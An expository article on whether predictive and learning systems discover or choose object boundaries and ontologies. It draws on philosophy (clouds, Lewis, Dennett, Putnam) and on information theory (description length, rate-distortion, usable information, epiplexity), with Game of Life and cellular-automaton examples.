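# Are object boundaries and ontologies discovered or chosen by predictive and learning systems?

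## What it means for a boundary to be discovered or chosen

Any animal, person or computer program that predicts its own observations does so in terms of some set of things, kinds and variables, called its ontology. (Philosophers also use the word for what exists independently of any such system.) An infant follows a rattle as one thing that stays whole while it moves, and a weather model uses pressure, humidity and temperature. Where an ontology comes from is an old question in metaphysics, often framed with Plato's image of carving nature at its joints. It has become a practical question in cognitive science and machine learning, where researchers build systems that sort their observations without being given the categories. The two usual answers are that such a system discovers its divisions and that it chooses them.

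From the ground, a cloud seems to have an edge. Up close, it is a swarm of droplets that thins out gradually, and many surfaces could equally well count as its boundary. The philosopher David Lewis described this case in 1993, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many* (2003) opens with it. The puzzle goes back to Peter Unger in 1980. If each of those surfaces encloses something that looks and rains like a cloud, there seem to be millions of clouds where everyone sees one. Nobody has this trouble with a coin on a table. People find the same edge by sight and by touch, and pushing one side moves the whole coin.

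The coin and the cloud differ in degree. Lewis also mentions a rusty nail, where steel passes gradually into rust that merely rests on the nail, and the edge of a coin that sheds atoms is gradual too. But the coin's candidate edges all lie within a layer far thinner than a fingertip can feel, so all ordinary ways of finding the edge give the same result. The cloud's candidate edges lie much further apart, and different ways of finding the edge give different results. *Clouds, their edges, and how to define them*, an essay from a cloud physics group, points out that a definition based on condensed water never puts the edge in quite the same place as one based on how the cloud blocks light.

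### Objects, kinds and variables

Discussions of boundaries tend to conflate three questions. The first is where an object's boundary lies, such as where Everest stops and the ground next to it begins. An object boundary is the line, in a given description, between what belongs to one thing and what does not. The second is where a category's boundary lies, which matters when asking whether the rise behind a village is a mountain or a hill. A category boundary is the line between things of one kind and things of another. The third is which variables to use in the description. A geographer can describe the same terrain without mentioning mountains by giving the height of the ground at every point.

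Answering one of these questions leaves the others open. Two surveyors can agree that Everest is a mountain but disagree about which slopes belong to it. The coin has a sharp boundary, but it is a coin rather than a token because a government issued it. The number of protons in the nucleus distinguishes gold from every other element, but it doesn't help us decide where a lump of gold ends and the dirt on it begins. So a good argument that some kinds exist independently of us may have no bearing on objects.

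The choice of variables can even affect whether a thing seems to exist. Smith and Mark (2003) say in *Do Mountains Exist?* that the answer depends on the context in which someone asks. Mountains clearly exist as objects of everyday thought and action, but a table of ground heights has no entry for a mountain.

### Three senses of "chosen"

Saying that a system chose a boundary can mean that somebody decided on it, that training or evolution fixed it, or that the system's limits left no alternative. Satellite measurements of cloud provide an example of each.

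People decided where the border between Maryland and Pennsylvania runs. Smith (2019), in *Drawing Boundaries*, calls this a *fiat* boundary, roughly one produced by human demarcation, and contrasts it with a *bona fide* boundary, which consists in some real physical discontinuity. Cloud science has fiat boundaries too. Software that detects cloud in satellite images compares each pixel with a clear-sky background and counts the pixel as cloudy when the difference exceeds a threshold, which someone has to set. *What is a Cloud* (2012), a conference abstract about such settings, suggests that the best answer to its title may be to ask "why do you need to know?"

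Official definitions are also decisions, and they differ. The World Meteorological Organization's *Definition of a cloud* requires minute particles of water or ice that are suspended in the atmosphere and "usually not touching the ground", and it allows some particles of smoke or dust. The American Meteorological Society's glossary entry *cloud* requires the droplets or ice particles to be visible, and it separates cloud from fog only by fog's closeness to the ground.

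Training or evolution can also set a boundary without anyone deciding where it goes. In one long satellite record, clouds are detected by neural networks that learned from the measurements of an orbiting laser instrument. Engineers picked the training data and the measure of error, but training determined which pixels count as cloud, without a hand-written rule. The American definition includes the word "visible", so it depends on the human eye, which evolved to respond to a narrow band of wavelengths.

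An agent's limits also restrict which boundaries it can draw. Every known agent is bounded, meaning that it has limited memory, computing time and data. For example, a satellite camera whose pixels are a kilometre wide cannot separate small fair-weather clouds from the gaps between them, whatever threshold the engineers choose.

Boundaries of this forced kind are hard to classify as either discovered or chosen. They depend on the agent, as chosen boundaries do, but the agent did not choose them. A second agent with the same limits and the same task, looking at the same sky, might well end up with the same boundary, which makes them seem more like discoveries. Showing that a boundary depends on the observer is therefore not enough to show that it is arbitrary.

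### Varying the agent and varying the world

To test whether a boundary is discovered or chosen, we can keep the world fixed, change the agent's senses, memory, training or goals, and see whether the boundary moves. We can then keep the agent fixed and change the world.

The edge of a coin is a very clear case of a discovered boundary. A person looking at the coin, a blindfolded person touching it and a robot gripper would all find the edge in the same place, and swapping in a larger coin would move it. The Maryland–Pennsylvania border, by contrast, is chosen. Levelling a hill or diverting a stream would leave it where it is, but a new agreement between the two states could move it.

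Many instruments have observed the same planet over the same years, so their records can show whether the boundary of a cloud depends on the observer. The atmospheric scientist Steven Ackerman told Basu (2005) that what researchers define as a cloud depends on the instrument they use. For 2008 to 2015, satellite records put the share of the globe under high cloud at 12 to 37 percent, mainly because instruments and methods differ in how well they detect thin, wispy cirrus. The boundary therefore depends on the observing system, but it also depends on the world, since the records mostly show the same variation in cloud with latitude and season. When researchers weight each high cloud by how strongly it emits infrared radiation, the five records that measure this directly all give a figure within about one percentage point of 15 percent. Estimates of how much these clouds affect outgoing heat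 therefore differ very little, even though the instruments differ considerably in how faint a cloud they count.

Agreement between agents is evidence that a boundary was discovered only if the agents differ in the respects that matter. People have similar eyes, hands and body sizes, so a boundary that every person finds could still be a product of what they have in common. If a boundary changes with the agent, that change alone doesn't show whether the agent chose it because of its limits or because of its objective. Finding out requires changing the limits while keeping the objective fixed, and then the reverse, which is easier with a computer program than with an infant.

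Two agents may also be measuring different quantities. *Clouds, their edges, and how to define them* proposes placing the edge of a cloud where the air is neutrally buoyant, between the air inside, which tends to rise, and the air outside, which tends to sink. Buoyancy changes sign there, so an engineer has no threshold to set, and two good instruments ought to agree on the location. One can still ask why buoyancy rather than opacity should define the edge. The essay leans towards dropping the split between cloud and clear sky and treating the two as differing in degree.

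### Terms from information theory

Much of the technical work on boundaries uses a few terms from information theory. Coins will do to illustrate them.

Entropy measures uncertainty. It is the average number of bits per observation that the best possible code needs over a long run. A quantity X that takes each value x with probability p(x) has entropy H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits.

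Mutual information is the amount by which learning one quantity reduces the entropy of another on average: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty left about X once Y is known. The upward and downward faces of a tossed fair coin share 1 bit, because seeing one tells you the other. Two fair coins tossed separately share no information.

Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of trick coin that look alike. One kind lands heads 90 percent of the time, and the other lands tails 90 percent of the time. Someone draws a coin and tosses it twice. The first toss helps them predict the second. After a head, the chance of another head is 82 percent, and the mutual information between the tosses is about 0.32 bits. But if the person already knows which kind of coin it is, the first toss doesn't help them predict the second any better. The tosses are then conditionally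 independent given the kind of coin. In general, two quantities are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, knowing either one doesn't help predict the other.

The sort of coin is also a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes but that a model uses to explain what people do observe. Someone who saw only a long list of paired tosses could come to believe there were two sorts of coin, even if they couldn't tell them apart by looking. We can then ask, as with clouds and mountains, whether that person discovered the two sorts or just found them useful.

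Description length is the number of bits needed to state a model plus the number needed to state the data given the model. A plain record of a thousand coin tosses takes a thousand bits. If the coin lands heads nine times in ten, a code built around that bias needs about 470 bits on average, plus a few more to state the bias. The model is worth including because it saves more bits than it takes to state.

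Coarse-graining means treating many detailed states as one state. A hundred coin tosses can produce 2¹⁰⁰ different sequences, and recording only the number of heads reduces these to 101 possibilities. The count keeps everything needed to estimate the coin's bias, but it discards the order of the tosses, which is where evidence of a faked record would be.

### The Game of Life

Disputes about objects are easier to examine in a world whose laws everyone knows completely, because they cannot come from ignorance of the laws. The standard example is the Game of Life, which the Cambridge mathematician John Conway devised and Martin Gardner introduced to the public in his *Scientific American* column in 1970. Someone sets up a starting pattern, and the rules determine everything that happens afterward.

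The world is an endless grid of square cells, each either live or dead. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. At each step, all cells change at once according to these rules:

- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live.
- A live cell with fewer than two or more than three live neighbours dies.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live.

Some patterns never change, such as a two-by-two block of live cells. A row of three, which Conway called a blinker, flips between horizontal and vertical for ever. The glider is a pattern of five live cells that travels. These are its first four steps, with # for a live cell:

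```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4

. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

After two steps, the glider has shifted slightly and become its own mirror image across a diagonal. After four steps, it has its original shape again, one cell further down and one to the right. On an otherwise empty grid, it repeats this cycle forever.

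No cell has moved, though. Cells only switch on and off, and after eight steps the glider occupies none of the cells it started from. The rules deal with single cells and their neighbours, so a person could compute every future state of the grid without the idea of a glider. Someone who has the idea can skip most of that work and predict that in four hundred steps the same shape will be a hundred cells further along the diagonal, as long as nothing gets in its way. The glider's boundary is still open to argument. It might be just the five live cells, or it might include the dead cells around them, which have to stay clear of other live cells for the glider to keep going. The philosopher Daniel Dennett later used the game in arguing about when a pattern counts as real.

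Realists about boundaries think that some divisions are correct regardless of who makes them, while conventionalists think that divisions hold only relative to the concepts or purposes of those who make them. On a middle view, the differences exist independently of the agent, but which ones it marks depends on its limits and purposes. A remark by the logician Gottlob Frege, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Boundary* (2004), fits this middle view. He said that the North Sea is objective even though we choose which stretch of water to call by that name.

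## How compression draws a boundary around an object

Someone who follows a glider across the grid tracks one moving thing instead of a changing set of cells. The argument from compression tries to explain why any agent with limited resources would do something similar. Such an agent cannot store or predict every detail of what it observes, so it needs short descriptions. When parts of the data vary together, a description that treats them as one thing is shorter than one that lists them separately. An agent that keeps its shortest descriptions therefore keeps those groupings and their boundaries.

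The first step is needed for learning as well as for saving storage. Li (2026) argues in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* that an agent couldn't learn from raw observations because they almost never repeat. To learn that thunder follows lightning, an agent has to count two different flashes as the same sort of event. Li puts the chance of any exact repeat among T observations at about 1 − exp(−T²/2N), where N is the number of possible observations. A sensor with a hundred black-or-white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible images. If it takes ten images a second for eighty years, the chance of a single repeat is about 1 in 4 billion. That figure assumes all images are equally likely, which is unrealistic, since a sensor facing a blank wall would record the same image constantly. But with millions of pixels and a little noise in each, exact repeats become very rare even for the wall.

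So the agent has to coarse-grain, which means treating different states as the same. *A Structural Theory of Cognitive Representation and Problem Solving* (Jakovac and Telcs, 2026) defines an object class as a set of states of the whole world that differ only in irrelevant details. For example, a book is the same book wherever Mars is. To decide which details it can drop, the agent needs a way to measure how much information a description requires.

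### The two-part code

The usual way to count is by description length, written as a two-part code. For a model H and data D, with L for length in bits, the total is

L(H) + L(D | H).

The minimum description length principle is to pick the model that minimizes the length of the model plus the length of the data described using it. Both lengths must be counted, because a model that allows anything is very short but leaves all the data to be described, while a model that contains a copy of the data leaves nothing to describe but is as long as the data.

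This rule is closely related to ordinary probabilistic inference. As *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026) explains, the best code uses −log₂ p bits for an event with probability p. If we set the length of a model H from its prior probability in the same way, the total length for the model and data D is −log₂[P(H) × P(D | H)], so the model with the shortest total description is the most probable one given the data. A model whose total is one bit shorter than another's is twice as probable.

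A simple example shows how this produces an object. Two patches, each made of 25 black-or-white pixels, move over a plain grid of 32 by 32 cells. Stating a patch's position takes 10 bits because the grid has 1,024 cells, and stating one patch's offset from the other also takes 10 bits. The patches change velocity 25 times, at regular intervals, and each time both make the same change. Stating a change takes 4 bits because there are 16 possible velocities.

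| Part of the description | As two objects | As one object |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance of the 50 pixels | 50 bits | 50 bits |
| Starting layout | 20 bits (two positions) | 20 bits (a position and an offset) |
| 25 changes of velocity | 200 bits | 100 bits |
| Total | 270 bits | 170 bits |

The first two rows are the model, which takes 70 bits in either description. The two-object description is longer only because it includes the motion twice instead of once.

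If the patches instead move independently, knowing the first patch's velocity no longer helps predict the second's, so any description needs another 100 bits for the second patch. The one-object description grows to 270 bits, and the saving disappears. In an intermediate case, the patches move together for twenty changes and independently for the last five. The shortest of these descriptions then treats them as one object that breaks in two. It takes 70 bits for the model, 80 for the shared changes, 5 to say when the break happens and 40 for the separate changes, or 195 in all.

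However, an agent could describe the first case as two objects, the second of which always copies the first. This description would also take 170 bits, plus a few more for the copying rule. Recording the shared motion once shortens the code, but code length barely distinguishes one object from two closely linked ones.

Bird (2022), in *Special Composition for Objects and Properties*, proposes that things are parts of an object when that object allows efficient, if lossy, compression of information about them. Beni (2024), in *Constraining the Compression*, objects that a fleet of ships might steer by the stars of the Little Dipper. The stars would then compress information about the fleet's course for the sailors, but the ships are not parts of the constellation. Bird also requires the parts to form a maximal collection that cannot be divided. Beni finds this condition too vague to exclude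 this case and would look for a physical force that binds the parts.

More data can narrow the gap. Pushing one side of a coin moves the whole coin, but if someone holds back one ship in a fleet, the others sail on. When the data includes such interventions, the ships' motions have to be described separately, and describing the fleet as one object loses its advantage. An agent that can only watch may not be able to tell a rigid body from a fleet whose ships always move together.

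### Contested pixels

The patches had clean edges from the start. In a photograph of a cat on a sofa, an agent also has to decide which pixels belong to which. Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, treats this as a competition between descriptions. Write K(x) for the length of the shortest program that produces x, and K(x | y) for its length when y is already available. If someone splits an image I into parts P₁ and P₂, the split wastes

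K(P₁) + K(P₂) − K(I)

bits. A cut through the middle of the cat wastes many bits, because both halves then need a description of the same fur. A cut along the cat's outline wastes far fewer.

This gives a rule for a small block of pixels X near the edge. The block should go to part 1 if

K(X | P₁) + b₁ < K(X | P₂) + b₂,

where b₁ and b₂ are the bits needed for the boundary that each choice would leave. A tuft of fur goes to the cat, since the rest of the cat already supplies most of its description. The boundary terms stop the outline from wandering off to collect every stray pixel of the right colour.

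The same formula seems to allow a trivial answer in which P₁ is the whole image and P₂ is empty. That split wastes nothing, so the formula alone doesn't seem to explain why a scene has more than one object. Hu explains this by the agent's limits. No program can compute K in general, so a real agent compares only the codes it has and can run. If one code covers the entire image, a second code specialised for cats will describe the cat's pixels in fewer bits, so those pixels will be assigned to the second code. On this account, a scene has several objects because no single code the agent can run describes all of it well. An agent with better codes might therefore divide the scene differently.

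Working programs already place boundaries in this way. *Parameter-free Video Segmentation for Vision and Language Understanding* (2025) describes a program that divides a film into scenes by finding the division with the shortest total description. The program encodes the frames of each scene by how they differ from the scene's average. Splitting a long, varied scene can make these differences smaller, but it adds another average to the description, and this trade-off determines the number of scenes. Compression can also set the boundaries between categories. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* describes classifiers that learn one model per class and assign a new item to the class whose model compresses it best.

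### Gliders and computing time

In these examples, an object makes the description shorter. The Game of Life shows that this is not always why an object is useful.

A full record of a grid of 2,000 by 2,000 cells, run for 4,000 steps from a random starting pattern, would take about 16 billion bits. The same run can be reproduced from the rule, which takes a few lines, and the starting grid, which takes 4 million bits. This shorter description doesn't use the concept of a glider. A code word for "glider" would shorten the description of a starting grid that someone had filled with gliders, but not of a random one. An agent that had unlimited time and cared only about the number of bits would therefore have no use for the concept.

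Suppose an agent wants to know where a glider will be after 4,000 steps, with nothing in its way. Applying the rule to every cell at every step takes 4 million × 4,000 = 16 billion updates. An agent that has the concept of a glider can instead shift it 1,000 cells along each axis, because a glider moves one cell along each axis every four steps. Here the concept saves computing time rather than bits. According to *Detecting emergent processes in cellular automata with excess information* (2011), the coarser description also has a simpler structure, in which one unit that passes through four phases replaces nine cells with 2⁹ possible outputs.

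The figure of 16 billion is for the most naive method. A program that updates only the cells on or near the glider needs about 25 updates per step, or 100,000 in all, and it already separates the glider's neighbourhood from the empty grid around it. Other exact methods, such as Hashlife, are also much faster than the naive one. *Visualizing computation in large-scale cellular automata* (2021) notes that they work by exploiting redundancy in the pattern. Both approaches reduce the advantage of the glider description, but they rely on the same regularities.

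A single criterion covers both kinds of saving if the agent compares only models that it can run in the time it has. This excludes using the rule and the starting grid to predict distant steps, because that takes too long. Among the remaining models, one that includes gliders predicts later grids better and so needs fewer bits to correct its predictions. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use this restricted search to define epiplexity, their measure of learnable structure. They point out that the model with gliders is longer than the rule, because it has to include the different patterns, their speeds and what happens when they collide.

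Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on a simpler, one-dimensional automaton called rule 54, which also produces gliders. One neural network had to predict a distant state directly, while another could work through the states in between. With little computing power, the direct network did better, and it learned more structure as its computing power grew. Above a certain level, the step-by-step network suddenly did better, and the amount of learned structure dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think this network had probably learned the simple rule and was running it. They measured only the amount of structure, so the claim that it consists of gliders and their collisions is an inference. The result does fit the prediction that an agent with more computing power can sometimes do without objects that an agent with less needs. They expect this to be unusual, because with natural data more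 computing power should normally reveal more structure.

### Where a flower ends

Gliders and patches are simple enough that it is obvious what to track. John Wentworth, who researches the theory of abstraction, posed a harder problem. In his example, a simulation of a garden includes every molecule, and a user draws a line around one flower at the start. How should a program define the flower so that it can keep track of it from then on?

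The obvious definitions fail one after another:

- The flower can't be the set of molecules inside the line at the start, because a living flower replaces most of its molecules.
- It can't be the region of space inside the line, because the flower might move.
- Appearance doesn't work either. The flower will bloom and wilt, and the one beside it may look just the same.
- Defining it as one instance of a recurring pattern fails if the garden has only one flower.
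- A connected region of dense matter works in air, but not if someone dips the flower in a bucket of water.
- A definition based on cell membranes and the flower's DNA is more promising, but some microscopy techniques expand a specimen and burst its cells, and it still seems to be the same flower afterwards. Nor would the definition help with a chair.

For any boundary that the program might draw through space and time, Wentworth's replacement measures how much someone would need to know about the inside to predict everything far away. It does not mention petals, cells or DNA. If the boundary follows the flower, a short summary is enough. The flower's shape and colour affect passing insects and the light that reaches a distant eye, but the motion of the air in between wipes out almost every effect of how its cells are arranged.

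If the boundary stays put while the flower moves, the summary becomes enormous. The flower is inside the boundary at first and outside it later, and its cells keep roughly the same arrangement throughout. The early arrangement is therefore excellent evidence about something that now counts as far away, and the summary has to include all of it. The proposal is to choose a boundary for which the summary is as short as possible compared with slightly different boundaries. The molecules can turn over and the petals can open without changing this, and a bucket of water scrambles the fine detail about as well as air does. (Natural latents, a later idea, build on the same kind of summary.)

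One problem with the proposal is that a contorted boundary could keep the summary short by following every particle that touches the flower. Wentworth's remedy is to count the boundary's complexity along with the length of the summary, much as Hu counts contested pixels. The method also accepts too many objects. A petal qualifies, which seems right, but so does the flower minus one particular cell, which people would not normally consider an object. Wentworth accepts this, and points out that people can track such an object once someone has described it to them. The north half of the flower does not qualify, because its fine structure continues straight across the cut.

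The argument also relies on uncertainty. An observer who knew every molecule's position and could calculate its future exactly could already predict the later flower, so a summary would add no information. Wentworth suggests that such an observer could still ask what would happen if someone interfered with the flower, and that the boundary should account for those effects too. The proposal is still a sketch and has not been tested on a simulated garden. He suggested trying it first on a wave, which also moves and changes its particles but is much easier to simulate.

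### Smaller budgets and coarser ontologies

So far, the agent has reproduced its data exactly or ignored whatever didn't matter. Most agents have to accept errors, and how many they accept depends on their budget. Rate–distortion theory, which Claude Shannon developed, describes the trade-off. Let X be what happens and X̂ the agent's version of it. A distortion function d(X, X̂) gives the cost of each kind of error. The smallest number of bits per observation that keeps the average cost down to D is

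R(D) = min I(X; X̂), over all encodings with average d(X, X̂) ≤ D.

I(X; X̂) is the mutual information between X and X̂. Allowing more error never raises R(D). Inverting the formula gives the smallest average error an agent can achieve with a given number of bits.

Suppose the two patches still move together, but after each change of velocity the second patch ends up either exactly in place or one cell to the right, with equal probability. An exact description now needs 5 bits per change: 4 for the shared velocity and 1 for the second patch's position. An agent that has the capacity for this description has two loosely connected parts in its ontology.

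An agent with only 4 bits cannot fully encode both the velocity and the wobble. If errors are measured by how far they misplace the patches, it should drop the wobble, because getting the wobble wrong puts one patch one cell out, while a wrong velocity carries both patches further off at every step. The agent then represents the patches as a single rigid object and misplaces the second patch half the time. With 4.5 bits, the best possible code gets the wobble wrong about 11 percent of the time. With 3 bits, the agent cannot distinguish all 16 velocities and has to merge some of them.

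As the budget shrinks, distinctions disappear, starting with those whose loss adds the least distortion. Jakovac and Telcs call the reverse process refinement and give the division of dogs into breeds as an example. The order in which distinctions disappear depends on the distortion function, so a different function could have preserved the wobble and blurred the velocities instead.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, describes the same trade-off without the formula. He imagines two people betting on the next item in a series of data. Jones uses a simple pattern that is often wrong and allows for that in his odds. Brown uses a more complicated pattern with an error rate of only 5 percent. Jones may earn just as much as Brown, because his calculations are quicker and he can place more bets. Dennett adds that evolution usually settles such choices before any individual can. In an example he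 borrows from the philosopher William Wimsatt, an insect-eating bird tracks individual insects, while an anteater averages over an area full of ants. Insects are therefore countable things to the bird, while ants are more like a substance to the anteater. However, the two animals differ in what they need as well as in how much they can track.

### What the data contribute

According to this argument, agents keep boundaries because without them they would need more memory or time than they have. The patches show that these boundaries also correspond to something in the world. The agent's memory, its code and the storage needed for each item were the same in both versions. Only the motion of the patches changed, and this changed how much the agent saved by treating them as one thing. Li similarly says that agents have to compress because of their physical nature, and can do so because of how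 the world is.

Similarly, *Emergence Explained* points out that a run of the Game of Life goes exactly the same way whether or not anyone notices the gliders. This counts against the idea that gliders are an extra force acting on the cells. But it also means that the regularity a glider-tracking agent relies on exists whether or not the agent uses it.

An agent's limited memory cannot create such regularities. Hu cites a standard counting result that at most 1 in 2ᶜ strings of a given length has a description more than c bits shorter than the string itself. There are too few short descriptions for more strings to have one. Fewer than one grid in a thousand can therefore be shortened by more than 10 bits, regardless of the observer. Pure noise has almost nothing to group. In experiments in *Local Compositional Complexity* (2025), random noise had a longer total description than speech or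 photographs, but nearly all of that description consisted of raw values rather than repeated structure.

The counting result holds for any coding language fixed in advance. It limits how many grids can have short descriptions, but the language partly determines which grids those are. The argument so far doesn't establish which language an agent should use.

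## Why some encodings are useful and others useless

An encoding is a rule that turns observations into symbols from which someone can recover all or part of those observations. Some encodings would leave an agent unable to use anything it had recorded. Suppose someone encrypts a million-bit photograph with a secret, randomly chosen 128-bit key. The output is also a million bits long, and anyone with the key can recover the photograph exactly. Encryption is therefore an encoding that loses no information, but to a person without the key, the output looks like random noise.

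### What encryption costs an observer

Take first an observer with unlimited computing power. Let X be the photograph, K the key and C the encrypted version. The observer's remaining uncertainty about the photograph is

H(X | C) ≤ H(X, K | C) = H(K | C) + H(X | K, C) ≤ 128 + 0.

The first step holds because uncertainty about the photograph and the key together is at least as great as uncertainty about the photograph alone. In the last step, the key contributes at most 128 bits of uncertainty, and the photograph adds none because anyone who has both K and C can decrypt it. If photographs like this one have an entropy of 300,000 bits, the encrypted version shares at least 299,872 bits of information with the original.

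This observer would lose almost nothing, because they could decrypt C with every possible key. Nearly all strings of a million bits look like static, so only the right key would produce a photograph. But there are 2¹²⁸ keys, and a computer that tried a trillion every second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all, nearly a billion times the age of the universe. Unless the cipher has a weakness, an observer with realistic computing power loses the whole photograph.

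Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a string, is also nearly the same for the photograph and C. Adding the cipher and the key to the shortest program for the photograph gives a program for C, so the shortest program for C is at most a few thousand bits longer, although no compression software would ever find it. Neither measure accounts for how long decoding takes.

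### Putting the computing budget into the measure

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a similar case. Encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, but that is no help to someone who cannot break the cipher. Their remedy is to fix the set V of predictors that an agent is able to use, and to count only the information that those predictors can exploit:

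H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that any f in V can reach

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here f[x](y) is the probability that the predictor f assigns to y given x, and H_V(Y) is the same quantity for an agent that sees nothing. If V contains every possible predictor, the result is ordinary mutual information.

How much information an agent can use depends on how that information is encoded. Suppose a lamp is on when exactly one of two switches is up, and each switch is up half the time, independently of the other. The two switches together determine whether the lamp is on, so they share 1 bit of information with it. But an agent that can look at only one switch learns nothing about the lamp, so its usable information is 0 bits. Suppose the switches are instead recorded with one symbol for whether they match and another for whether the left one is up. This record can be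 converted to the original and back, but the same agent, still limited to one symbol, can now get the full bit by reading the first.

No computation on X can increase its mutual information with Y, a standard result called the data processing inequality. Computation can increase usable information, as when someone decrypts a message. Usable information also depends on direction. Multiplying 89 by 97 is easier than finding the factors of 8,633, so a bounded agent can learn more about the product from the factors than about the factors from the product.

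Finzi and colleagues see two gaps in this measure. It limits the time a predictor takes to run but not the time an agent needs to find it, so the best predictor in V might be one that no realistic training would reach. It also measures only how well the agent can predict, not how much the agent had to learn. An agent has little to learn from either a blank wall, which is easy to predict, or static, which is impossible to predict.

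Epiplexity separates the two. Finzi and colleagues consider only programs P that, for data of n bits, can do two jobs within T(n) steps: give the probability of any possible data, and generate samples with those probabilities. Among these they take the program P* with the lowest value of

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length and E is the average over the data that might occur. This is the two-part code with a time limit. The length of the winning program, S_T(X) = |P*|, is the epiplexity. The rest, H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], is the time-bounded entropy, which covers everything that still looks random at that budget. Coin tosses have a high H_T and almost no S_T, since the program "all sequences are equally likely" is very short. An endless 010101 has very little of either.

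Encrypted photographs should come out like coin tosses, and they do. The relevant theorem concerns pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a random seed of k bits into n bits that no polynomial-time test can tell from real noise. ("Polynomial-time" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.) For the output of such a generator G,

H_T > n − 2 − nε and S_T ≤ c + nε,

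where c is a constant and ε is the tiny advantage that the best test has over guessing. Take a 128-bit seed and a million bits of output. The Shannon entropy is 128 bits, because the seed determines everything else. An observer without the seed finds nearly a million bits of randomness and next to no structure. Many ciphers work by combining the message, bit by bit, with a string of this kind.

Adding a time limit to Kolmogorov complexity would not have given this answer, because the generator with the right seed written into it is a short, fast program for the output. Epiplexity avoids the problem because P* has to do well on average over all seeds, so nobody can write the right one into it in advance.

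The theorem depends on the existence of such generators, which modern cryptography assumes but nobody has proved. It also describes what happens as k grows, so it does not strictly apply to a key of exactly 128 bits. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, illustrates this limitation with chess. Perfect play on an ordinary board might take 10⁶⁰ steps, which is formally "efficient" because the number is fixed. He thinks such absurd constants are rare enough for results of this type to keep their explanatory force until someone shows otherwise.

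### Reading structure off a training run

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate S_T and H_T with neural networks. They measure how much information training put into a network's weights. Counting the bits in the weights would overstate what the network had learned, since a large network has millions of weights even after training on very little.

The simpler of their two methods needs only the training curve. At each step the network predicts the next piece of data before training on it, and its loss is the number of bits needed to encode that piece. Subtracting the loss that the finished network would have had on the same piece, and adding up over the whole run, gives

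S_T ≈ Σ [log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_M(Zᵢ)],

where Zᵢ is the data at step i, Pᵢ is the network at that step and P_M is the finished network. On a graph, this is the area between the curve and its final level. Suppose the loss falls steadily from 5 bits per symbol to 3 over the first million symbols and then stays flat. The area is a triangle of 1 million bits, which is the estimate of S_T. If the data to be described has 10 million symbols, H_T is 30 million bits. With noise the curve never falls, and with a trivial pattern it falls at once, so in both cases the area is close to zero.

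This estimate subtracts one overestimate from another, so it is not a strict bound. The stricter method trains a second network, the student, on data that the first network generates. Rebuilding the student requires only enough bits at each step to correct for the difference between the two networks' predictions, and the sum of those bits is the length of an actual code for the student. The stricter method takes two to ten times as long to run as the simpler one. The simpler estimate is usually several times larger, but the two correlate well, especially among datasets of a similar type. With either method, Finzi and colleagues try many network sizes and training lengths, and keep the combination that gives the shortest total description within the budget.

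Their clearest experiment uses elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, where a cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules. Networks received a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. The estimates cover 100 million symbols of output.

| Rule | A cell's new value | Training loss | H_T | S_T |
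|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Fell quickly and levelled off | Low | Low |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's value, flipped if the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | Made no progress | Maximal | None found |
| 54 | Its own value, flipped if either neighbour is 1 | Kept falling slowly | Medium | High |

Under each of these rules, the first row completely determines the later one, so the Shannon entropy of the later row given the first is zero. Each rule also takes only 8 bits to write down, and rules 30 and 54 differ only in which cells cause a flip. But 48 steps of rule 15 only shift the row by 48 places, while rule 30 scrambles it too thoroughly for the networks to undo, and rule 54 produces gliders that a network can learn to track.

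A smaller version of rule 30 behaves much like a cipher. With 32 cells and only 4 steps, networks could learn the rule. Finzi and colleagues then hid up to five cells of the starting row. The networks still reached the best possible loss, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as it would if they were trying every combination. Five hidden bits have only 32 combinations, but a 128-bit key has far too many to try.

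The order of the symbols can matter too. Finzi and colleagues wrote out the same chess games in two ways, with the moves followed by the final board or the board followed by the moves. Networks found the board-first games harder to predict, but those games had the higher epiplexity. After some extra training, the networks that had learned from them did about as well as the others on chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. The encoding that was easier to predict had taught the networks less. (Finzi and colleagues are careful to say that epiplexity measures the amount of structure, which may or may not be relevant to a given task.)

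All of these estimates come from transformers, the type of network behind most language models, so they show what a transformer can extract on a given compute budget rather than what the best program could. Finzi and colleagues expect this to matter little where the estimates for different datasets differ widely.

### Putnam's rock

Encryption makes an encoding useless by making it too slow to decode. If decoding takes no computation, the problem is the opposite, because almost anything can serve as an encoding of anything else.

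The best-known argument of this kind comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. According to *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which builds on the argument, Putnam had done more than any other philosopher to establish the view that minds are computations. In 1988 he turned against that view, claiming that every ordinary physical object, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton (a machine with a limited set of states and rules that determine which state comes next).

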